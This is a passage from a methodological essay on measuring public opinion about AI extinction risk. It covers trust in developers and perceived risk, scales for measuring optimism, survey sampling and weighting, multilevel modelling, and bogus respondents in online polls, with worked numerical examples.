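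Most people know little about how AI works, but that may not make trust matter more for AI than for food. In 2000, Siegrist and George Cvetkovich reported that trust in the authorities was related to perceived risk only when people felt they knew little about a hazard. But when Pauer and colleagues repeated that study with 1,070 people instead of 90, people who felt well informed tended to rely on trust slightly more than those who didn't. In exploratory analyses, trust also mattered slightly more to people who felt they had little control over a hazard. Most people are in that position with extinction from AI, but AI wasn't among the 33 hazards studied.

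For genetically modified food, the evidence favours the view that a general attitude towards the technology shapes both trust and perceived risk, over the view that trust shapes perceived risk. Nobody has shown whether this is also true of AI, and both effects could play a part. If trust affects perceived risk, an AI company could reduce people's fears by accepting outside audits, but if a general attitude shapes both, people who dislike AI may dismiss the audits as public relations.

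### What a panel or an experiment would add

In a *panel* study, researchers question the same people more than once, which shows whether distrust or higher perceived risk came first. Suppose two people give AI the same risk rating in 2027, but one trusts the developers and the other doesn't. If the distrustful person gives a higher rating in 2028, the distrust came before the increase in perceived risk. To check the reverse, researchers can test whether people with the same level of trust in 2027 but different risk ratings differ in trust in 2028.

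Pauer and colleagues cite a study on nuclear power in which trust five months before the Fukushima accident predicted how people responded to the risk afterwards. The accident can't have caused the earlier distrust, but an existing dislike of nuclear power might explain both the distrust and a stronger reaction afterwards. Three or more rounds of interviews would help, because researchers could compare each person with their own average and see whether perceived risk rises after someone becomes less trusting than usual. *The stability of risk and benefit perceptions*, by Connor and Siegrist, followed people's views of gene technology for two years, so a study of this length is feasible.

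An experiment could separate the explanations more directly by randomly assigning people to read one of three texts. The first would describe how the head of an AI company broke a promise unrelated to AI, such as a pledge to give money to charity. If readers then rated AI as more dangerous, that would suggest that trust affects perceived risk. The second would describe an AI system, built by a university hospital, that detects cancer early. This text would not mention AI companies, so if it made readers trust them more, a general attitude would be the likely reason. The third would cover an irrelevant topic, for comparison.

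Such an experiment would need a large sample. Suppose the story about the broken promise lowers trust in the industry by half a point, or 0.27 standard deviations. Even if the whole correlation of −0.39 came from trust affecting perceived risk, the increase in perceived risk would be only

0.27 × 0.39 × 1.62 ≈ 0.17 points

With 500 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about

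1.96 × 1.62 × √(2/500) ≈ 0.20 points

so the researchers could easily miss a real effect. With 2,000 in each group, the margin would be about 0.10 points, which should be enough.

A short text may not change trust much, since trust normally depends on what people and organisations do over months or years. In *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management* (Mayer and Davis, 1999), employees' trust in top management rose after their company introduced a way of assessing their work that seemed fairer. Employees' views of management's ability, benevolence and integrity helped to explain the increase. Researchers could similarly survey a panel before and after an AI developer accepts independent audits, and ask about a competitor that hasn't accepted them for comparison.

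## Measuring optimism and pessimism

Optimism might make people both trust AI developers and see little danger in AI. To check this, a survey has to measure optimism, but researchers use that word for several different things.

### Four kinds of optimism

*General optimism* is a person's tendency to expect good outcomes in life. Psychologists usually measure it with the Life Orientation Test, which Michael Scheier and Charles Carver published in 1985 and later revised. The revised version has ten statements, such as "In uncertain times, I usually expect the best", and respondents rate their agreement with each from 0 to 4. None of the statements mentions technology. Three are optimistic, three are pessimistic, and four are fillers that disguise the purpose of the test. The analyst ignores the fillers, reverses the scores of the pessimistic statements, and adds up the six scores for a total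 between 0 and 24.

*AI optimism* is the expectation that AI in particular will do more good than harm. People can be optimistic about AI whether or not they are optimistic in general. Someone who expects a long and happy life, for example, can still think that AI will make the world worse.

The belief that science benefits society is more general than optimism about AI. People who credit science with vaccines and clean water may regard AI as an exception.

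*Unrealistic optimism* is the belief that one's own future will be better than the facts justify, typically that bad things are more likely to happen to other people. The psychologist Neil Weinstein made it a standard research topic with a 1980 study of college students. People can be unrealistically optimistic about their own lives without being optimistic about society.

### One scale or two?

Many polls place optimism and pessimism at opposite ends of a single scale. These four invented respondents, who rate AI's likely benefits and dangers from 0 to 10, show what that hides:

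| Respondent | Benefit | Danger | Benefit minus danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Carla | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Dev | 2 | 8 | −6 |

Ana thinks AI might cure most diseases and might also kill everyone. Ben thinks AI is a fad. A single scale from pessimism to optimism puts both in the middle, although Ana would probably want governments to spend on AI safety and Ben would see no point in it. Views like Ana's are common among AI researchers. Most of those in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

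If benefit and danger really were opposite ends of one scale, ratings of the two would have a correlation close to −1. Lins de Holanda Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, asked 159 Americans about the "singularity", the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and starts improving itself. Respondents rated four good consequences, such as more jobs, and four bad ones, such as more loneliness. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of only −0.38. Some of the shortfall is noise, since the two sets had reliabilities of 0.78 and 0.77, but correcting for that gives

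−0.38 / √(0.78 × 0.77) ≈ −0.49

which is still only halfway to −1. The same people had a favourable attitude to AI on average (4.79 on a scale from 1 to 7) and a fear of the singularity somewhat above the midpoint (3.38 on a scale from 1 to 5).

Some researchers give each respondent separate scores for positive and negative attitudes towards AI. *Tool, Threat, Tutor, Talk, and Trend* describes one such measure, the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale. Its positive half covers beliefs about AI's benefits, such as its usefulness and the economic opportunities it creates, and its negative half covers worry, mistrust and lack of control. The two scores can also predict different views. In the German sample of *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, negative attitudes towards ChatGPT predicted seeing it as a potential danger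 to humanity, and positive attitudes predicted seeing it as a useful assistant.

Other researchers prefer a single score. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) cites work suggesting that people have a general disposition towards AI that researchers can meaningfully measure. A correlation of about −0.5 is compatible with that. A single score captures a person's overall leaning quite well, but it doesn't identify people like Ana, who matter most in research on extinction risk because they would happily use AI and still want someone to restrain it.

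### What an "equally" option does

Pollsters who use a single scale can add an answer for people who expect as much good as harm. Hatz and colleagues note that a substantial share of respondents choose this option when a survey includes it.

Pew Research Center, a non-partisan US polling organisation, offered it in a comparison of experts with the public. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, report on 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts. Although the report dates from April 2025, the answers date from August to October 2024. Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years* gives the full results for AI's effect on the United States:

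| Expected effect over the next 20 years | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 56% | 17% |
| Negative | 15% | 35% |
| Equally positive and negative | 23% | 33% |
| Not sure | 6% | 16% |

The headline gap is 56% against 17%. Almost half of the public took neither side, however, compared with 29% of the experts. Among people who did take a side, the shares expecting a positive effect were

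56 / (56 + 15) ≈ 79% of experts

17 / (17 + 35) ≈ 33% of the public

so "one in six Americans is optimistic about AI" and "one in three Americans with a clear view is optimistic about AI" both describe the same data. If Pew had forced everyone to choose between positive and negative, the public's 17% could have become anything up to 66%, depending on which way the others went.

The "equally" answer means people don't have to claim a view they don't hold, but it again puts Ana and Ben in the same group. A pollster could separate them by splitting that answer into "large benefits and large harms" and "little effect either way". Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), a survey of 5,023 adults, instead asked people to describe AI's risks and its benefits in their own words.

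Answers to a second question in the expert survey show that some experts had mixed views. About 20% thought AI was likely to cause major harm to humans, but only 15% expected its overall effect on the country to be negative, so at least 5% thought major harm was likely without expecting a negative effect overall. Among the public, 35% thought major harm was likely. "Major harm to humans" could mean anything from mass unemployment to extinction, so none of these figures is an estimate of extinction risk.

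The size of the gap also depends on who counts as an expert. Pew's researchers emailed authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences, and the results represent only those who replied. Of the male experts, 63% expected a positive effect, against 36% of the female experts. An overall figure of 56% implies that roughly three-quarters of the experts were men. If half had been women who answered the same way, the figure would have been about

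(63 + 36) / 2 ≈ 50%

and the gap with the public would have been 33 points instead of 39. That is still a very large gap, so the make-up of the expert sample explains only a small part of it.

### "I worry that AI will take over the world"

In *P(doom) versus AI optimism* (2025), the study that deals most directly with optimism and doom, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of Princeton University examined whether ordinary Americans share the extreme fears that make the news. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the method. In June 2023, 402 US residents aged 18 to 65 took part through Prolific for $12 each. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to spend at least ten minutes with one of three chatbots (ChatGPT, Replika or Anima) just before the survey. The others went straight to the questions.

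Most people disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI is very bad" and "I worry that AI will take over the world". They tended to agree more with positive statements about AI. They were divided on whether AI should have moral rights and tended to reject the idea that chatbots and robots would make good companions.

The chatbot session apparently made little difference. OwnYourAI's *P(doom) Versus AI Optimism*, a summary by a company that sells AI consulting, reports no significant change in attitudes, except that people who had just used a chatbot were less interested in talking to another one. If the two groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on the difference between them was

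1.96 × √(2 / 201) ≈ 0.20 standard deviations

so a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation could easily have escaped notice. Ten minutes is also very little compared with the months that many people have now spent using AI.

More agreeable people (who tend to be kind and cooperative) took a more favourable view of AI's large-scale impact, as did people who had better social skills, had higher self-esteem or enjoyed exploring new technology. Lonelier people and those higher in *neuroticism*, the tendency to feel anxious and upset, took a less favourable view. These associations hint that answers about AI partly reflect how people feel about life in general, but they can't show whether the trait or the view of AI came first. Someone who dislikes AI, for example, may avoid new technology for that reason.

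The term "p(doom)" is confusing here because Guingrich and Graziano use it for an extreme negative attitude, measured by how far people agreed with statements, rather than for a probability. Someone who gives AI a 15% chance of ending humanity should disagree that it "will take over the world", because they think it probably won't. The median estimate in the Rethink Priorities poll, which also took place in June 2023, was 15%, so the two results are compatible even though one sounds reassuring and the other alarming.

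OwnYourAI reports an average "p(doom)" score of 3.40 on a seven-point scale with a neutral point of 4. This score can't be converted into a percentage, so reporting it as the public's p(doom) would be wrong.

The data are also old. People answered seven months after ChatGPT's release, before most of the AI systems in use today existed. Hedrih's March 2026 headline used the present tense, though the survey was 33 months old. The study helps show how personality relates to attitudes, a relationship that may change slowly, but it is poor evidence of how many Americans fear AI now.

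### Rating the end of humanity

A survey can ask about many specific things AI might do instead of asking about AI in general. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues wrote 71 short scenarios for the next ten years, from AI driving cars to "AI destroys humanity". They showed 15 of these, chosen at random for each person, to 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of whom were also in Germany.

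For each scenario, respondents rated how likely it was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative they would find it if it happened. The scales had six points and no midpoint, so people with no opinion had to lean one way. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

| Average rating | Experts, all scenarios | Public, all scenarios | Experts, "destroys humanity" | Public, "destroys humanity" |
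|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25 | 13 | −76 | −20 |
| Risk | 19 | 35 | 31 | 42 |
| Benefit | 15 | −5 | −76 | −29 |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 | −81 | −43 |

Experts saw more benefit and less risk than the public, but even they were slightly negative about AI overall. The researchers estimated that benefit counted about three times as much as risk in experts' overall judgement, and about twice as much in the public's. Two people who agree on AI's risks and benefits can therefore still judge it differently.

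The public's ratings of risk and benefit also came closer to forming a single scale from pessimism to optimism. The correlation between the two ratings was −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among experts. Brauner and colleagues suggest that people adjust the two ratings to be consistent with each other. Some of the correlation may also come from the random selection of scenarios, because anyone given fifteen unpleasant ones would rate risk high and benefit low.

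The likelihood ratings for "destroys humanity" are easy to misread as probabilities. The six-point scale had no numbers that meant anything to respondents, only the labels "will not happen" and "will happen" at its ends. A person who thinks the chance is 2% might choose the lowest point or the second lowest, and a person with no idea might choose one of the middle two. The public's −20 corresponds to the third-lowest point, just below the middle. It would be a mistake to read it as a 40% chance of AI destroying humanity within ten years, or the experts' −76 as a 12% chance.

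The comparison with experts is safer, since both groups used the same scale, but each scenario reached only some of the respondents. On average, about

119 × 15 / 71 ≈ 25 experts

and 232 members of the public rated each one. If the 25 experts' ratings varied as much as experts' likelihood ratings generally did (a standard deviation of 67), the margin of error on their −76 would be about 26 points. The 56-point gap is too large for chance to explain, but its exact size means little.

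Members of the public gave the destruction of humanity an overall value of −43 and AI supervising people's private lives −51. Taken literally, they thought surveillance was worse than everybody dying. They can't have rated destruction less negatively because they doubted it would happen, since they were told to assume it would. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that quick ratings of imaginary scenarios capture feelings more than careful judgements. People can easily picture being watched, and they may have treated the end of humanity as science fiction. Whatever the reason, the ratings don't measure how bad people would really consider extinction.

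### Optimism about oneself

In his 1980 study, Weinstein asked students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. The students tended to rate their own chances above average for good events and below average for bad ones. If everyone had judged correctly, the differences would have averaged zero.

Asking people only whether their risk is above or below average is a cruder measure, and it can show unrealistic optimism where none exists. If 10 people in 100 have a 41% risk of an illness and the rest have a 1% risk, the average risk is 5%, and 90 people are right to say that theirs is below average.

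Weinstein's method can't be applied to human extinction, because extinction would kill the respondent and the neighbour alike. Asking about AI's effects on oneself and on society comes closer. Pew asked Americans whether AI would benefit or harm them personally, and 24% said benefit, 43% said harm and about a third weren't sure. At first sight, people were more pessimistic about themselves than about the country, for which 35% expected a negative effect. But the personal question seems to have had no "equally" option, which pushed more people onto one side or the other. Among those who took a side, the optimists were

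24 / (24 + 43) ≈ 36%

for themselves, compared with 33% for the country. There is little sign here that people expect AI to spare them in particular.

Guingrich and Graziano's survey also separated the personal from the social, with questions adapted from a scale of attitudes towards robots. OwnYourAI's summary gives these averages, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | For the respondent | For society |
|---|---|---|
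| Positive impact | 4.20 | 5.29 |
| Negative impact | 3.15 | 5.06 |

The negative row looks like unrealistic optimism, since people expected much less harm to themselves than to society. But they also expected less benefit to themselves, so they may have thought that AI wouldn't affect them much. In the society column, people on average agreed both that AI would help society and that it would harm it, which a single scale would hide. These figures are secondhand, so anyone who needs them should check them against the paper.

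Brauner and colleagues asked about risk to society as well as to the respondent, but left the social ratings out of their analysis because the two were strongly correlated. That made sense for their purposes, but a strong correlation doesn't show that people rated the two risks equally. If everyone had rated their personal risk one point lower than the risk to society, the correlation would still have been perfect. The data are public, so other researchers could check whether the ratings differed.

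*On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* comes closest to measuring unrealistic optimism about AI itself. The study of 543 people introduced a measure of "AI pessimism aversion", an overly optimistic view of AI's benefits that neglects its dangers. But judging a view to be overly optimistic requires knowing how dangerous AI is, and a person who sees no danger in AI may be right. Weinstein could show that a group was mistaken without knowing anyone's true risk, because the group's answers were inconsistent with each other. The AI measure also overlapped strongly with simple questions about positive and negative attitudes to AI, so it may capture little more than ordinary AI optimism.

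### Belief in science

Flanders and Nungsari's analysis of the World Values Survey is the largest study to link views of AI to broader beliefs. It covers 40,960 people in 24 countries, interviewed from 2024 onwards. Interviewers asked them whether AI was good or bad for humanity, without offering "equally" as an option.

Of those who chose a side, 19,389 said good and 14,414 said bad, which makes 57% favourable. But 4,730 people said they had never heard of AI, and others didn't know or gave no answer. As a share of the whole sample, only

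19,389 / 40,960 ≈ 47%

had a favourable view.

Flanders and Nungsari trained a statistical model to predict whether a person thought AI was good or bad from their answers to other questions. The best predictor by far was whether the person thought science and technology make the world better or worse. Given one random person who thinks AI is good and one who thinks it's bad, the model identified which was which about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the science question, the figure fell to about 75%. The model used 287 pieces of information about each person, many of which overlap, so removing even an important one can have little effect. When the researchers built a separate model for each country, the science question was regularly among the ten best predictors in 20 of the 24 countries, while the next most consistent predictor was in only five.

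The relationship between belief in science and favourable views of AI was strongest in a group of ten countries that includes Sweden, Japan and the United States. In that group, a one-standard-deviation increase in belief in science went with a rise of about 14 percentage points in the chance of a favourable view. The study found no clear relationship in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, yet those four countries had the highest average share of favourable views, at 66%. A pollster therefore can't assume that people who like AI do so because they believe in science.

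The two questions are numbered 118 and 121 in the survey, so they were probably asked close together. People who had just said that technology improves the world may have wanted to sound consistent, which would exaggerate the relationship. The AI question was also only about whether AI is good or bad for humanity, so someone who thinks AI will probably be wonderful but has a 10% chance of killing everyone could reasonably answer "good".

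### Expecting the end of the world

Some people expect the world to end soon regardless of AI. In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire about such beliefs in six pilot studies with 2,079 people, then used it in a preregistered study of 1,409 US adults. Nearly a third of the adults believed the world would end in their lifetime. The team recruited Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and non-religious people. Non-religious respondents thought the end less imminent than religious ones did, so the overall share depends on the sample's religious mix.

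The questionnaire measures how near people think the end of the world is, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will cause it, how much control they personally have over it, and whether it will ultimately be good or bad. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* describes the end as something people may fear or welcome. A poll that treated everyone who expects the end as a pessimist would misclassify believers who expect something better to follow. Evangelical Protestants and Muslims tended to take this more positive view.

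*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that each respondent then read about one randomly chosen category of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. The technological category included unregulated AI. People who thought the end was near, or that humans would cause it, considered their assigned risk more severe. Those who thought the end was near were also more supportive of extreme measures, such as martial law or spending a huge share of the national budget on the problem. People who expected God to bring about the end were less supportive of such measures.

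These patterns held after the researchers accounted for neuroticism, conservatism, religious fundamentalism and a tendency to believe conspiracy theories, so the beliefs seem to be more than a by-product of an anxious personality. But only about 280 people read about technological risks, and AI was just one of those risks, so the study is stronger evidence about reactions to global risks in general than about reactions to AI.

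Respondents to surveys on extinction may have different events in mind. Someone who expects God to end the world by 2060 might answer "100%" to a question about human extinction from any cause and "0%" to the same question about AI, or might answer "0%" to both because they believe that souls survive. An open question asking what respondents had in mind would help to tell these cases apart.

### How optimism could distort the link between trust and risk

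People who generally expect things to turn out well may expect companies to behave responsibly, and may also expect humanity to survive whatever the companies do. Optimism would then both raise trust and lower estimates of extinction risk.

In the AIMS supplement, trust in the AI industry had a correlation of −0.39 with perceived risk. A *partial correlation* estimates how much of such a relationship would remain among people with the same level of optimism. If *t* stands for trust, *r* for perceived risk and *o* for optimism, and each *c* is the correlation between the two things in brackets, the formula is

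partial correlation = [c(t,r) − c(t,o) × c(r,o)] / √[(1 − c(t,o)²) × (1 − c(r,o)²)]

The product in the numerator is the correlation between trust and perceived risk that optimism alone would produce. The denominator adjusts for the smaller variation in trust and perceived risk among people who are equally optimistic.

Suppose that optimism has a correlation of 0.5 with trust and −0.5 with perceived risk. Both of these figures are invented. The calculation is then

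[−0.39 − 0.5 × (−0.5)] / √[(1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.25)] = −0.14 / 0.75 ≈ −0.19

Trust would then account for less than 4% of the variation in perceived risk among equally optimistic people, compared with 15% in the original figures. Other invented correlations give very different results:

| Optimism and trust | Optimism and perceived risk | What remains of −0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.36 |
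| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.19 |
| 0.62 | −0.62 | −0.01 |
| 0.4 | 0 | −0.43 |

In the last row, optimistic people trust companies more but see as much risk as anyone else. Controlling for optimism then slightly strengthens the relationship between trust and perceived risk, because it removes differences in trust that are unrelated to risk.

Measuring optimism unreliably makes it look less important than it is. If the true correlations are 0.5 and −0.5 but the optimism scale has a reliability of only 0.7, the same formula gives −0.26 instead of −0.19. An analyst might then overestimate how much of the relationship is independent of optimism.

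General optimism is a better control variable than AI optimism because it concerns life as a whole. Controlling for AI optimism would be a mistake, because the belief that AI will do more good than harm already includes a judgement about harm. Comparing people with the same AI optimism therefore removes much of the variation in perceived risk that the analyst wants to explain. If trusting a company leads people to expect good things from AI, controlling for AI optimism also removes part of the effect of trust.

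None of these studies appears to have measured general optimism directly. Guingrich and Graziano measured neuroticism and self-esteem, which are related to it, and the German survey measured trust in other people and readiness for technology. Flanders and Nungsari used eleven broad measures of values and social position, none of them general optimism. The study of AI pessimism aversion measured *locus of control*, which is how much control people feel they have over their own lives. Nobody yet knows whether the real correlations are nearer 0.2 or 0.5, so the −0.19 remains an illustration.

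A pollster could cheaply add the six scored statements from the Life Orientation Test to a survey that already asks about trust and extinction, along with one question about science and separate questions about AI's benefits and dangers. Thinking about human extinction might make people more pessimistic about everything else. To check, the pollster could put the optimism statements first for a random half of the sample and last for the other half.

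## Choosing and weighting the sample

Even a carefully written survey describes the public only if the people who answer it resemble the people who don't. This is hardest to guarantee in online surveys, which account for most research on opinion about AI. Dreksler and colleagues report that 91% of the 175 studies in the AI SHARE database ran online.

### Where respondents come from

A *probability-based panel* is a group of people whom a pollster recruits at random and surveys repeatedly. According to Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the state of polling, Pew picks home addresses at random from a list of all those in the United States, contacts people there by post, and lets them answer online or by phone. People can't volunteer to join the panel. Pew pays members an average of $11 per survey, and recruiting them costs extra.

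Telephone pollsters also select people at random, usually by phone number. Monmouth University did this for its January 2023 poll of 805 adults. Interviewers' wages make the method expensive, and many people ignore calls from numbers they don't recognise.

Opt-in samples are much cheaper. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities recruited 2,523 Americans through Prolific in a single day, as Elsey and Moss (2023) report in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*. Each person got £0.75 (about $0.93) for roughly five minutes' work, so the payments came to about

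2,523 × $0.93 ≈ $2,350

At Pew's average rate, paying the same number of people would have cost nearly $28,000, although Pew's surveys may well take longer.

Students and event audiences are even cheaper to survey. *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (Ovi, Fierro and Smith, 2025) surveyed a whole university at a cost of four $25 gift cards.

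| Source | Cost and speed | Who is missing | AI study that used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability-based panel | High; about a week once the panel exists | People who ignore the invitation or drop out | Pew's 2024 survey of 5,410 adults |
| Telephone sample | High; about a week | People who don't answer unknown numbers | Monmouth's January 2023 poll |
| Large opt-in panel | Low; often a day or two | People who are offline or would never join a panel | YouGov's April 2023 polls |
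| Prolific | About $1 a person for five minutes; one day | The same, and people who dislike online tasks | Rethink Priorities' 2023 US polls; the tournament's college graduates |
| Mechanical Turk | Low; hours or days | Much the same as Prolific | The 2018 test of "go extinct" against "be wiped out" |
| Students | $100 in prizes; ten days | Everyone else, and students who ignore the email | Ovi and colleagues |
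| Event audience | Almost nothing; minutes | Anyone not interested enough to come | The Harvard survey |

Amazon Mechanical Turk stopped accepting completed tasks on 30 September 2026, so nobody can repeat the 2018 test on the same pool of workers to see whether opinion has changed.

According to Pew Research Center, opt-in polls can give results similar to those of probability polls when they measure what all adults think about a broad topic. Opt-in polls are less accurate for young adults and for rare beliefs and behaviours. An opt-in poll may therefore be enough to show that about half of adults are concerned about AI, but not whether 1% or 5% are certain that it will kill everyone.

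### Weighting step by step

Suppose 60% of a poll's 1,000 respondents are graduates, in a country where graduates are 38% of adults. Among the graduates polled, 40% are concerned about extinction from AI, compared with 60% of the other respondents.

To find each group's weight, the analyst divides the group's share of the population by its share of the sample. The analyst then multiplies the number of concerned respondents in the group by that weight.

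| | Graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 600 | 400 |
| Weight | 0.38 / 0.60 ≈ 0.63 | 0.62 / 0.40 = 1.55 |
| Concerned, before weighting | 240 | 240 |
| Concerned, after weighting | 152 | 372 |

The raw figure is 480 out of 1,000, or 48%. The weighted figure is

(152 + 372) / 1,000 = 52.4%

so weighting turns a concerned minority into a concerned majority. This is an improvement only if the graduates who took the survey think like graduates who didn't, and likewise for the others.

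Real polls weight on several traits at once. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, matched a Pew opt-in sample to census figures on combinations of age, gender, education, race and region. He then trimmed the weights, limiting the most extreme ones. Without trimming, one person with a weight of 20 who answers 100% would add 2 percentage points to the mean extinction estimate in a 1,000-person poll.

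Analysts can also calculate a weighted median. They sort the answers from lowest to highest, add up the weights in that order, and take the answer at which the sum reaches half the total.

### The price in precision

Weighting makes a sample more representative but usually less precise, because the result depends more heavily on fewer people. The *design effect* measures the loss. It is the variance of an estimate divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would give. When the weights average 1, the average of their squares is a good approximation. In the invented poll, that is

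0.60 × 0.63² + 0.40 × 1.55² ≈ 1.20

The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect. A poll of 1,500 people has a margin of 2.5 percentage points before weighting. With a design effect of 1.8, it becomes

2.5 × √1.8 ≈ 3.4 points

which is what a random sample of 1,500 / 1.8 ≈ 833 people would give. The pollster has paid for 1,500 interviews and got the precision of 833.

Imagining the Digital Future (2025), a research centre at Elon University, reported a design effect of 1.37 for a survey of 500 Americans who had used large language models. This raised the margin of error from 4.4 to 5.1 points. The AI Policy Institute's margin of 4.9 points on 1,053 people implies a design effect of about 2.6, if weighting accounts for all of the excess over the margin for a simple random sample of that size.

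Weighting was worthwhile in the invented poll because it moved the estimate by 4.4 points and widened the margin of error only from 3.1 to 3.4 points. Weighting on a trait unrelated to views on AI would widen the margin without correcting the estimate.

These margins assume random selection. Nobody knows how likely each person was to join an opt-in panel, so Mercer had to start by assuming everyone was equally likely to join. An opt-in poll's margin of error is therefore only a guess, even for the sampling error it is meant to cover.

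### Rethink Priorities' statistical model

Matching many traits at once soon becomes impossible with simple weights. Six age groups, four levels of education, two sexes, four racial groups and 51 states (counting Washington, DC) make 9,792 combinations. Rethink Priorities had 2,444 usable respondents in April 2023, so most combinations would have been empty. Pollsters can instead match each trait separately, but this ignores how the traits combine.

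Rethink Priorities instead used *multilevel regression with poststratification*. In the first stage, a regression estimates how answers vary with people's traits. Elsey and Moss included age, sex, race, income, education, party, region, state, and the state's Republican vote share in 2020. They also let the effect of education differ by age and the effect of sex differ by race.

"Multilevel" means that the model trusts large groups more than small ones. Suppose that 15% of the whole sample think extinction from AI is likely. The sample includes just two young graduates from Wyoming, and both think so. Reporting 100% for that group would be silly, so the model pulls its figure towards the rest of the sample. In a simplified version, the pull is worth 20 imaginary respondents with average views:

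(2 × 100 + 20 × 15) / (2 + 20) ≈ 23%

If the sample has 200 young graduates from California, and 40% of them think extinction likely, the same pull hardly matters:

(200 × 40 + 20 × 15) / (200 + 20) ≈ 38%

A real model uses the data to determine how strongly to pull each group's estimate towards what the group's age, education and other traits would predict.

In the second stage, poststratification, the analyst multiplies the prediction for each combination of traits by the number of such people in the population. Elsey and Moss took those numbers from the Census Bureau's 2020 American Community Survey. The bureau doesn't ask about party, so Elsey and Moss estimated party membership from a large election study run by Harvard University. Poststratification would give the same 52.4% as simple weighting if education were the only trait and the groups were large enough for the pull not to matter.

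The method can use a trait only if the analyst knows how it combines with the other traits across the whole population. This wasn't known for how often people use the internet, which was a worry for an online poll. Elsey and Moss therefore ran a separate, ordinary weighting that included internet use, and the results barely changed. Where they differed, people who used the internet less tended to be more concerned about AI, so any excess of frequent internet users in the sample probably didn't exaggerate concern.

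### What no weighting can repair

Weighting and modelling both fail if people join a survey because its subject interests them. Suppose that 10% of the population follow the debate about AI risk closely and give a mean extinction estimate of 30%, while everyone else gives 5%. The true mean is

0.10 × 30 + 0.90 × 5 = 7.5%

If the followers are three times as likely to take the survey, they make up a quarter of the sample, and the mean becomes

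0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 5 = 11.25%

The analyst's estimate could still be 50% too high even if the sample matched the population perfectly on age, sex and education, because people who follow the debate differ from others in the same demographic groups. A larger sample would narrow the margin of error without correcting this bias.

Hiding the topic in the invitation, as Rethink Priorities did, keeps people from deciding whether to take a survey based on their interest in the topic. It can't correct the bias that arises if people who like technology are more likely to join online panels. The April 2023 poll may have had this problem. Elsey and Moss estimated that 48% of US adults expected AI to do more good than harm, while Monmouth had found 9% in its telephone poll less than three months earlier.

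They suggest that wording may explain part of the gap, because Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and their own question offered finer choices between good and harm. In Monmouth's poll, 46% expected equal amounts of good and harm, compared with 19% in theirs. Many people who leaned only slightly towards "good" may have chosen "equal" there, which could explain much of the gap. But some of it may still come from Prolific's members being keener on technology.

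A pollster can test for this by copying a question from a recent probability-based survey, such as one about how often people use chatbots. If 60% of the opt-in sample use chatbots every week and the probability-based survey found 40%, the opt-in sample over-represents AI users. The pollster can then weight on chatbot use as well, or at least warn readers about the imbalance.

### Careless and insincere answers

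Some people, whom Pew calls *bogus respondents*, don't try to answer truthfully. They rush through surveys to collect the rewards, and opt-in panels attract them because anyone can join, sometimes under several names. Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020) examined more than 60,000 interviews from six sources in *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*. They counted respondents as bogus if they took the survey more than once, reported living abroad, repeatedly gave irrelevant written answers, or approved of everything. Bogus respondents made up 7% of a crowdsourced sample, 4% to 6% of three opt-in samples, and 1% of each of two panels recruited by post.

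A small share can do a lot of damage to a mean extinction estimate. If the true mean is 10% and 4% of respondents type 100, the reported mean is

0.96 × 10 + 0.04 × 100 = 13.6%

The median barely moves. It becomes the answer that used to be at the 52nd percentile (0.50 / 0.96 ≈ 0.52), which is probably the same round number as before.

The share of people with an extreme view suffers most. If 1% of honest respondents are certain that AI will cause extinction, the poll will report about 5%:

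0.96 × 1 + 4 ≈ 5%

Polls on other subjects show how large such errors can be. In a 2022 experiment by Pew Research Center, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. In a YouGov poll for The Economist, 20% of respondents under 30 called the Holocaust a myth. Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud* reports that when Pew asked a probability sample, the figure was 3%.

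Bogus answers can also create false trends. In 2025, the Bible Society reported that monthly churchgoing in England and Wales had risen from 8% in 2018 to 12%. It withdrew the report in March 2026 after YouGov found fraudulent responses in its 2024 data (Research Live, *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*). Pollsters should be careful about a similar rise in the share of people who expect AI to end humanity.

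Not every bogus respondent would type 100. Kennedy and colleagues found that bogus respondents favour positive answers. Of those identified, 78% approved of Donald Trump's performance as president and 84% approved of Obamacare. In a survey on AI, such respondents would probably inflate estimates of both trust in developers and perceived risk, which would add to the effect of acquiescence on the relationship between the two.

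### Which checks work?

Traditional checks catch few bogus respondents. Kennedy and colleagues found that 84% of bogus respondents passed a typical *attention check*, which told people to choose "Silver" if they were reading carefully, and 87% passed a test for answering too fast.

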